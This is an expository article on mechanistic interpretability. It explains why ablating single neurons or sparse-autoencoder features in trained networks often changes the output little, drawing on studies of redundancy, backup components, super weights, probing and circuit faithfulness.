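# Why many neurons in trained networks have little causal effect, and what this means for finding circuits

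## What it means for a neuron to have a causal effect

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A basic experiment is to switch off part of a network, run it again and measure how much the output changes. The smallest part researchers usually test is a neuron, a unit that holds a single number. Many neurons respond to something recognisable in the input, such as past-tense verbs, yet switching one of them off may hardly change the output. The neuron may do nothing, or other neurons may supply the same information, and researchers often cannot tell which from this experiment alone.

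### Neurons, features and the margin

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes another. Most research on the question concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Each layer adds to that list twice. Attention heads add information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a computation on the one token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

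rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where rᵢ is the stream after layer i, aᵢ the attention output and mᵢ the MLP output. Every later layer therefore receives the sum of what all earlier layers wrote.

In a transformer, a neuron is one unit inside the MLP. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes it by two lists of weights and one number. The read weights w determine which inputs drive the neuron. The activation is the number a = φ(w · z), where z is the input to the MLP and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The neuron's whole contribution to the residual stream is a times the write weights c, which give the contribution its direction. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model often studied in this literature, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. Removing a neuron means changing a while leaving the weights unchanged.

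After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. To study one behaviour, researchers usually compare two logits. For example, in a sentence where Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, the right continuation is "Mary" and the plausible wrong one is "John". The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) computes it from log-probabilities, which gives the same number for single-token answers. A margin of 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) means that the model treats the right answer as about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

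A feature is a property of the input that a researcher can read from the network's activations, for instance that the text is in Spanish. One neuron may carry it, or it may lie along a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. To find such directions researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a longer list of feature activations,

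f = g(W(x − b) + b′)

and then rebuilds x from f. Here W, b and b′ are learned weights and g is a nonlinear function, traditionally one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training pushes most entries of f to zero, so that a few active features describe each input. A researcher can switch off a feature in the same way as a neuron or an attention head, and the word "component" covers all of them.

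### Three ways to remove a component

A transformer has no null value for a component, as Oskin points out, so removing one means replacing its activation with another value. This is called ablation, and it has three common forms. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on some other input.

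Zero, the mean and a resampled activation are all imperfect replacements for a neuron's activation. Zero is an arbitrary value for most components, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, because nothing in training makes it their default. SAE features are an exception, since they are zero by default. The mean can also be a value the network never produces. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre, which no input produces. Resampling always inserts a real activation, but a single draw is weak evidence, so *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends averaging the effects of many draws.

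When the experimenter picks the second input on purpose, resampling becomes patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with a question about landmarks:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component with its saved Louvre value.
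4. Record how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Patching can only reveal the effects of components whose values differ between the two prompts. A component that registers "this is a landmark" has nearly the same value in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect, even if the model depends on it heavily. Putting corrupted values into a clean run (noising) tests whether the component is necessary in that run, while putting clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

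### Causal weight

Let m be the chosen measure of the output, such as the average margin over a set of prompts. The causal weight of a set of components S is the drop in m when the experimenter removes S:

D(S) = m(intact) − m(S removed)

S can contain one neuron or thousands. D(S) can also be negative. For example, Gao and Gao found about two dozen attention heads that push the model away from predicting the label it saw most recently, and knocking them out nearly tripled the margin.

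A value of D(S) is hard to interpret without knowing the measure, the inputs and the replacement value used to compute it. Probability can mislead as a measure. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is coarser still, because it changes only when the answer does. They prefer the margin because contributions to the residual stream add up almost linearly in it, and because a component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally leaves it unchanged.

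The replacement value matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports removing the 1 per cent of units most responsive to grammatical agreement, once by replacing their activations with zeros and once with means. The resulting accuracy drops correlated at 0.988 or above in five models but at 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. The choice matters most when nearly all components are replaced. When Oskin kept only the components that a method had selected for a prediction and replaced all the others, the model still produced the same token in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values. Replacing only the selected components changed a similar share of predictions with all three, between 74 and 81 per cent.

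It is also uncertain what D(S) measures, because replacing an activation shifts the residual stream, and some places in a network may be fragile to any shift of that size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested this on image classifiers. It compared each mean ablation of a block with a control that applied the same change with its channels shuffled, which kept the size and place of the shift but removed its relation to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision network, the real and shuffled versions did almost equal damage. In DeiT-Small, a network built on attention alone, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than its control, so the test can detect lost content. The near-tie in MambaVision is partly because ablating a block there lowers accuracy so little, by 0.11 to 0.34 points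 on average depending on model size.

### Two units and three outputs

Single removals and joint removals can disagree, and a network of two units is enough to show how. Let units A and B both have activation 1, let removal set a unit to 0, and let m be the output. Define the interaction as the effect of removing both minus the sum of the separate effects:

I(A, B) = D({A, B}) − D({A}) − D({B})

| Output | D({A}) | D({B}) | D({A, B}) | I(A, B) |
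|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |
| Minimum of A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| Sum of A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |

When the output is the maximum of the two units, either unit alone keeps it at 1, so removing one has no effect and the output falls only when both are removed. When the output is the minimum, removing one unit brings it to 0, and removing the second has no further effect. When the output is the sum, the effects of the two removals add. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates.

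D({A, B}) − D({A}) is the damage from removing B once A is already gone, so I(A, B) is how much more damage removing B does when A is absent than when A is present. The interaction is positive when A and B back each other up, because the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages, and negative when one depends on the other in series.

Interactions of both signs occur in GPT-2 small. In the task with Mary and John, three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) pairs the heads that detect the repeated name with the heads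 that use this information to suppress it. All 36 pairs had negative interactions, as expected when one head uses another's output.

Testing pairs can also miss a joint effect. If three units feed a maximum, removing any one or two of them leaves the output unchanged, so every pairwise interaction is 0. The output falls by 1 only when all three are removed. Gong and colleagues account for this with higher-order interactions, one for every subset of the removed components. Together with the single effects, these interactions add up exactly to the joint effect.

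The word "redundancy" is used in two senses, which can lead to opposite conclusions. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses it for joint effects smaller than the sum of the individual effects, as in the minimum row of the table. The sense that matters for missed components is that several components can each supply the same contribution, so none is needed alone, as in the maximum row.

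We don't know how often real networks contain a clean maximum. Mueller compares the case to two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one rock at a time reveals no cause. But Mueller also expects that the contributions of components with the same effect will often add, in which case removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

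### Circuits and their two tests

A circuit is a subset of components, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the part of the network that produces a behaviour. It faces two tests. Faithfulness asks how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is gone, and completeness asks how fully the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is gone. Write m(C) for the measure with only circuit C left intact, m(not C) for the measure with only C removed, m(all) for the full model and m(none) for the model with every component ablated. Arora and colleagues then use

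faithfulness = [m(C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(not C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so on the second formula lower is better.

Suppose a circuit contains only unit A. If the output is the maximum of A and B, A alone yields 1, so faithfulness is 1, a perfect score. Removing A leaves B, which also yields 1, so completeness is 1, its worst value. If the output is the minimum, it is 0 both when A acts alone and when A is removed, so both scores are 0. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore keep one of two duplicates and discard the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that described the name movers, introduced completeness as a separate criterion for this reason. Its circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's margin of 3.56, but the backup heads had shown that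 a close match was not enough for a full account.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because ablating everything outside the circuit removes components that make the answer less likely. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports that faithfulness usually rises quickly with the first components added and reaches 1 only after many minor ones are included. Researchers therefore often accept a score below 1 and leave out the components with small effects.

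### Why a unit can show a small effect

A neuron with a causal weight near zero may be in any of several situations, and they call for different conclusions.

- Nothing reads it. No later component responds to the direction in which the neuron writes, or the neuron is silent on the inputs tested. Here the neuron really is irrelevant to the behaviour. Mean ablation can produce a false case: if the activation is the same on every input, the mean equals the value it replaces and nothing changes, even if later layers rely on that constant.
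- Others duplicate it, as with the maximum. The neuron contributes, but the output stays where it was without it.
- Others cancel it. In a plain sum this does not hide a neuron: if A adds 1 to the margin and B subtracts 1, removing A still costs 1. The effect vanishes when B takes its input from A and writes the opposite, because removing A then removes the counterweight as well. Cancellation can also hide a whole group. Across eighteen models, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour.
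- It matters on few inputs. A neuron that moves the margin by 2 on one prompt in a thousand, and by nothing on the rest, has an average effect of 0.002.
- A backup replaces it. Another component that did little in the intact model becomes active once the neuron is gone, a form of what researchers call self-repair. The neuron then looks weak because something made up for its loss, and the backup looks weak because nobody has yet removed the neuron. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant unit in its activation, its gradient and its single-ablation effect, so no score built from these can tell the two apart.

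## How much the output changes when single neurons are removed

Removing one neuron from a trained network usually changes the output very little. A few neurons are exceptions, and some language models stop producing sensible text when a handful of neurons are removed. Researchers first measured this in image classifiers because they wanted to know whether the neurons that are easiest to interpret are also the most important to the network's performance.

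### Selective units in image classifiers

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer convolutional network for photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). A convolutional network applies each filter at every position in the image, so in the two larger networks a "unit" meant all the outputs of one filter. The team set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss, the error that training reduces, rose on test images.

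For each unit they also computed its class selectivity,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that drives it most and μ_rest its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

Removing more selective units did not do much more damage, which suggests that neither network relied mainly on them. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation.

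Morcos and colleagues found that units in later layers are more selective, but that removing units from early layers does more damage. Pooling all layers can therefore hide a relation between selectivity and damage that exists within each layer. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found such a case in small fully connected networks, in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They removed units cumulatively, in order of selectivity, because removing single units often had a negligible effect. Selectivity did not predict the damage across a whole network, but it did within one layer, at least in networks whose activation function turns negative numbers into zero. The earlier result still stands, since Morcos and colleagues had also looked layer by layer in their convolutional networks. Whether selectivity predicts damage therefore depends on the kind of network and on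 whether units are removed singly or in groups.

The size of the effects also depends on what a network has learned. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. These networks lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on true labels. They also trained 200 networks of identical design on the same CIFAR-10 images. The five that did best on new images were less affected by the removal of units than the five that did worst.

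### Overall accuracy and single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but showed that it can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. They studied two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over all scenes from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall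 accuracy by as much as 1 point.

The figures are compatible because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. A 23-point loss on one class adds only 23/365, or about 0.06 points, to the overall drop. Accuracy on a few classes also rises slightly when a unit is removed, which reduces the average drop further.

Looking at the worst-hit of 365 classes favours large numbers, since some class will probably lose a few images by chance. To help rule out chance as the explanation, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units in a layer, and found that this reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing single units did. They also found that the more selective a unit was, the more its removal hurt the worst-hit class. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy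 on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of units made a negligible difference.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some for none.

### Why averaging makes a rare neuron look weak

The same arithmetic applies to language models, where researchers usually average over tokens of ordinary text. If a neuron is active on a share p of the tokens, and removing it raises the loss by e on those tokens and by nothing elsewhere, its average effect is p × e. Compare two invented neurons:

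| Neuron | Share of tokens on which it is active | Rise in loss on those tokens | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 3 nats | 0.0003 nats |

The average effect of removing neuron A is 33 times as large as that of removing neuron B. But removing A lowers the probability of the right token by about 1 per cent, too little to notice in the text, while removing B divides that probability by about 20 wherever B is active. B could be the neuron that lets the model finish a rare surname.

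A small sample makes this worse. In 25,000 tokens, B is active about two or three times. If the tokens that activate B are scattered at random, about one in twelve samples of this size will contain none of them, and B's measured effect in those samples will be exactly zero.

Positive and negative effects can also cancel in an average. A neuron whose removal raises the loss by 0.1 on half of the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Some studies therefore average the absolute value of each change, which gives 0.1 here. This doesn't change the average for B, whose effect is rare rather than mixed in sign.

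### Which selective units matter

Many selective units have little effect when removed, even on the class they respond to. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested which selective units matter in four ImageNet networks: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For a given class, they sorted the units in each layer by how much more a unit responds to that class than to others and by how active it is overall. They divided the units into 16 equal-sized groups, set one group to zero at a time, and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes.

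In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet and VGG16, few other groups mattered. Removing that group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, whereas "junco", a bird, never fell by more than 60, regardless of the layer. Removing units that respond to other classes but not to the chosen one had no effect on the network's answer, even though a simple classifier could detect the chosen class from their activations. Part of the pattern follows from the method, because setting a very active unit to zero is a larger change than doing the same to a barely active one.

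Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation cannot settle whether a network needs selective units at all. Besides overlooking properties that several units duplicate, ablation damages a network whose other weights were trained with the unit present, so it cannot show what the network would have learned without it. They therefore changed the training instead, adding a term to the loss:

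loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

The training loss includes a term, weighted by α, that penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, setting α to −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 could lose nearly all its selectivity with a drop in accuracy of about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, to about 25 per cent in ResNet18 at the strongest setting.

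Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. They searched for the combination with the highest selectivity and found that the penalty lowered this maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

Image classifiers can therefore learn their task without most of the selectivity they normally develop. This is consistent with the findings of Zhou and colleagues, because a network that has learned to detect waterfalls with one unit may depend heavily on that unit after training.

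### How the effects are distributed in language models

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) measured the whole distribution of single-neuron effects in the last MLP layer of Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters. They mean-ablated one neuron at a time and recorded the average absolute change in loss. They sampled 25,088 tokens of web text and kept only correctly spelled English words in the rarer half of the vocabulary.

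Ranked from largest effect to smallest, the neurons fell into three ranges:

- The top 1.7 per cent had effects larger than the trend among the neurons below them would predict.
- About 11 per cent followed a power law, in which doubling the rank always divides the effect by the same factor.
- The remaining 87.4 per cent had effects that fell away faster still, and Liu and colleagues call their contribution negligible.

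The same three ranges were also reported in models of other sizes and designs. The top group did not stand out early in training, but it rose further above the power law as training continued.

The figure of 87.4 per cent marks where the curve bends, as found by an algorithm and then checked by eye, so it is not the share of neurons below some fixed effect size. It also applies only to rare words, and a neuron that handles punctuation or common words could land in the bottom range but still matter a great deal for those tokens. However, using the last layer rules out later repair as an explanation for the small effects, because no attention head or MLP comes after it to make up for a missing neuron.

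The effect may well differ in other layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compared neurons that recur in separately trained copies of GPT-2 with neurons that do not. Removing the recurring neurons raised the loss far more than removing the others, which often had a negligible effect. The first layer was the most sensitive, which matches what Morcos and colleagues saw in early layers of image classifiers.

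Removing randomly chosen neurons also has little effect in larger models. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) set groups of neurons to zero in several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity hardly changed when the neurons were chosen at random, but it rose when they were specific to one language or culture, mainly on text from that language or culture.

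Narrower behaviours can depend on very few neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of nine neurons for the plural ending -s, another nine for choosing between "there is" and "there are", and seven for copying from earlier text. The study tested every subset of each group on 100 prompts where the whole group had proved necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Because the prompts were selected this way, the results show what such a group can do but not how often the model relies on it. If a neuron serves only one of these behaviours, its average effect over ordinary text could easily be negligible, like that of most neurons.

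### Super weights and critical units

Some parts, at the other end of the distribution, cripple a model when they are removed. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies single weights, out of billions, that have this effect. Apple, whose researchers did the work, says that removing one weight is enough in some models. Super weights mostly sit in the MLP's output matrix, where each is one entry in a single neuron's write weights. Silencing that neuron would remove the super weight's contribution along with everything else the neuron writes.

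Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They set the published weights to zero in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in each. In OLMo-1B it rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on a four-choice science test fell to 27 per cent, close to guessing. In OLMo-7B perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, but accuracy on the same test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, so the size of the effect again depends on the measure.

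Subramanian and colleagues removed the weights with the largest values in five further models and found no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal. The test does not quite show this, because the five models may have super weights that are not their largest weights. It does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical units in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and then set the top-ranked units to zero one at a time until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In every model, between 3 and 45 units were enough. Three large models scored zero on all seven benchmarks after their critical units were set to zero. Some of these benchmarks were multiple-choice tests where guessing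 would have earned some points, which suggests that the models no longer produced readable answers.

Qin and colleagues call these units neurons, but most of them are outputs of the MLP's last matrix. Each is one coordinate of what the MLP layer adds to the residual stream, so it combines contributions from every neuron in the layer. Their results for the two matrices that feed the neurons better fit the meaning of "neuron" used here. In the models tested, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one from each matrix, so setting either number to zero makes the activation zero. Masking the ten top-ranked units of this kind raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B. Qin and colleagues describe this damage as mild, and it is mild compared with a total collapse, but the fourfold rise in the 1B model is far more than removing random neurons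 produces.

In models that take both images and text, critical neurons seem to be concentrated in the language-processing layers. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found that disrupting one model's recognition of dogs required removing either 20,000 neurons from its image encoder, about 8 per cent of them, or 70 from the module that passes image information to the language model. Perplexity rose only two- to threefold in either case. Removing a small set of critical neurons from the language model's MLPs, however, destroyed both comprehension and generation.

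Zero ablation may exaggerate how much information the critical units carry. Subramanian and colleagues link super weights to "massive activations", very large values that stay the same whatever the input. The rest of the model can depend on such a constant even though it carries no information about the text. Mean ablation leaves constants unchanged, so it might not cause the collapse.

The critical units also show how far single removals can mislead. Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B. The last column converts their perplexities into the rise in loss, whose effects can be added and compared:

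| Units set to zero | Perplexity | Rise in loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 0.01 to 0.03 nats |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 0.06 to 0.09 nats |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 0.24 to 0.33 nats |
| All four | about 1,590,000 | 11.4 nats |

Without the four units, the model does worse than if it guessed uniformly among its roughly 128,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000. The effects of removing each unit separately add up to 0.09 nats, and removing all four together has an effect more than 120 times as large. Removing only one unit at a time would have revealed four small effects and no sign of the collapse.

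## Features that can be read from a network but barely change its output

Many features of the input can be read from a network's activations with high accuracy but, like many neurons, barely change the output when removed. One reason is that networks carry information that later layers do not use. Another is that the tools for finding features may divide up the activations differently from the way the network uses them. A small ablation effect is not enough to tell which reason applies.

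### Why detection and use come apart

A common way to detect a property is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 1 when the sentence is in the past tense and 0 otherwise. A probe can predict the tense from x₂ without error. But if the later layers use only x₁, setting x₂ to 0 does not change the network's output. A probe can therefore accurately detect a property that the later layers do not use.

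We can use derivatives to describe the same distinction in a larger network. Let h be the activation vector at some layer, y the vector of output logits, and J the matrix of derivatives ∂y/∂h. A small change v in the activations changes the logits by about Jv. If Jv = 0, small changes along v have no effect on the output for that input, to first order, even if a probe can read that direction well.

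J plays no part in the usual way of training an SAE either. A standard loss is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h and λ sets how strongly training favours few active features. Giving a feature to a direction along which the activations vary a lot reduces this loss, whether or not a later layer reads that direction. An SAE may therefore waste much of its capacity on features that matter little to the network's performance, as *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) points out.

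Transformers probably carry some unused information, because what an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there after the last layer that uses it, unless a later layer cancels it out.

### Encoded but not used

Researchers using probes ran into this problem before SAEs became common. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's last layer, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

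Probes detected the beginnings of phrases with 85 per cent accuracy and the ends with 83 per cent, while always giving the same answer would score about 59 per cent. Removing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94 per cent. Removing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe detected with 90 per cent accuracy, cut it to 12 per cent. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

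In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 points for removing the same number of random directions. BERT seems to use phrase boundaries slightly even at this late stage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may use them mostly in earlier layers.

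Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, showed that the original removal method damages more than its target. When they repeated the experiment for fine-grained parts of speech, that method removed 765 directions from activation vectors of only 768 numbers, and removing 765 random directions did even more damage. A more precise method removed 45 directions. Word-prediction accuracy then fell from 94 to 65 per cent, while removing 45 random directions barely reduced it. BERT does use parts of speech, but less than the original figure suggested.

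Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test on phrase boundaries, but removing too much would make an effect look larger, so this flaw cannot explain why removing phrase boundaries did so little. However, the method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and BERT might still use the same information in some other form.

### Causal capacity in wider dictionaries

SAEs produce far longer lists of features than probes do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used SAEs with 425,984 features in total across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. For each pair of prompts, only about 10,700 to 31,100 features, or 3 to 7 per cent, had different activations on the two prompts and could therefore receive a causal score.

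Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tested whether a larger dictionary finds more features that matter. They start from the matrix J. For each layer they average JᵀJ over many inputs, take the eigenvalues of the result, and write pᵢ for the share of eigenvalue i in their total. The causal dimensionality of the layer is

κ = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If n independent directions affect the output equally and the rest have no effect, κ equals n.

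Computing J in full would take thousands of backward passes through the network for each input. Sarkar and Deka instead counted the SAE features with a noticeable effect, which they estimated by attribution patching. This method uses gradients to predict what an intervention would do:

sᵢ = average of |fᵢ × ∂L/∂fᵢ|

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and L measures how much the model's output probabilities differ between the original run and a patched one. The derivative is the rate at which L changes with fᵢ, so multiplying it by fᵢ estimates the effect of removing the feature. One backward pass gives this estimate for every feature.

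Sarkar and Deka then compared representational capacity with causal capacity in seven SAEs of increasing width, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Representational capacity is the number of features active on more than one token in 10,000. Causal capacity is the number of features whose score sᵢ exceeds a fixed threshold.

| | 16,384 features | 1,048,576 features | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational capacity | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6-fold |
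| Causal capacity | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35-fold |

The figure of 328 follows from the threshold, which Sarkar and Deka set so that 2 per cent of the features in the smallest SAE would pass. They found that causal capacity grew much more slowly than representational capacity as the SAEs got larger.

The difference in growth between causal and representational capacity depends on how features are counted. With a threshold three or ten times as strict, causal capacity grew three- to fourfold. With a threshold a tenth as strict, it grew 21-fold, faster than representational capacity. Sarkar and Deka attribute this faster growth to noise among the lowest scores, but it means that causal capacity grows more slowly than representational capacity only for features above a certain strength.

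The main comparison also kept the average number of active features per token the same at every width. In another set of SAEs, where this number varied, causal capacity rose from 328 to 28,801.

The scores ranked features much as exact patching did (correlation 0.84), but agreed far less with zero ablation (0.36) and mean ablation (0.19). A low score is therefore poor evidence that ablating the feature would have little effect.

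Sarkar and Deka estimate κ at about 1,990, out of a possible 2,304 for this layer. They fitted a curve to only four points, and the uncertainty range is 545 to 5,130, so the estimate gives only an order of magnitude. If it is roughly right, the layer has few unused directions. The many weak features would then reflect how the SAE divides those directions, rather than show that the network stores a great deal it never uses.

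### Interpretable features with no effect

Nobody knows the full list of properties that a natural language model ought to represent. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, avoided this difficulty by training small two-layer transformers on artificial languages with known rules. The three languages were matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, and simple English sentences. Over 99 per cent of the strings the trained models generated followed the rules.

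SAEs trained on the output of the first layer found features that matched those rules. In the arithmetic language, one feature was active exactly when the string needed one more expression to be complete. In the English language, one feature was active only on adjectives. Menon and colleagues then fixed each feature at different values between minus and plus its largest observed activation while the model generated text.

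Holding the arithmetic feature at a fixed value had no effect. Menon and colleagues report four unfinished strings that needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and the model supplied the correct number at every value they set. Fixing the adjective feature changed neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences.

The arithmetic model must use the number of missing expressions, since it outputs the right number of them. But the feature that correlates with this count has no effect on the output. The network may represent the count in another form, or more than once.

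Menon and colleagues got a different result for English by adding a term to the SAE's loss. The term penalises the SAE if mixing the features of two tokens in some proportion gives an output that differs from the same mixture of the two original outputs. The new SAEs contained features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that altered the text in the expected way. For example, strengthening the adjective feature made nouns more likely to follow. The network had not changed, so the earlier lack of effect had come from the original SAE.

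The added term is biased towards features whose effect on the output is close to linear. Using it revealed no features that affect the output in the bracket and arithmetic languages. Menon and colleagues think this is because those languages depend more on attention, which is strongly nonlinear.

In larger models, too, a feature can be readable but have little effect on the output. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored how well a language model could describe each SAE's features and how well those features worked for steering (adding a feature's direction to the activations to push the text towards a concept). The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30. When they amplified features one at a time, most barely changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens.

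Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction when a researcher adds it, but ablation shows whether the output depended on the activity already present along that direction.

### Features tied to a single word

Some features do have measurable effects. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million SAE features in six models for those that respond to one word and its variants. Removing such a feature should lower the logit of that word.

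The ablations targeted features whose write direction pointed towards a single token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model). They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text. The control ablations removed another feature of similar strength from the same SAE. Each test covered one layer of one model with one SAE. In 178 of the 208 tests, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls did.

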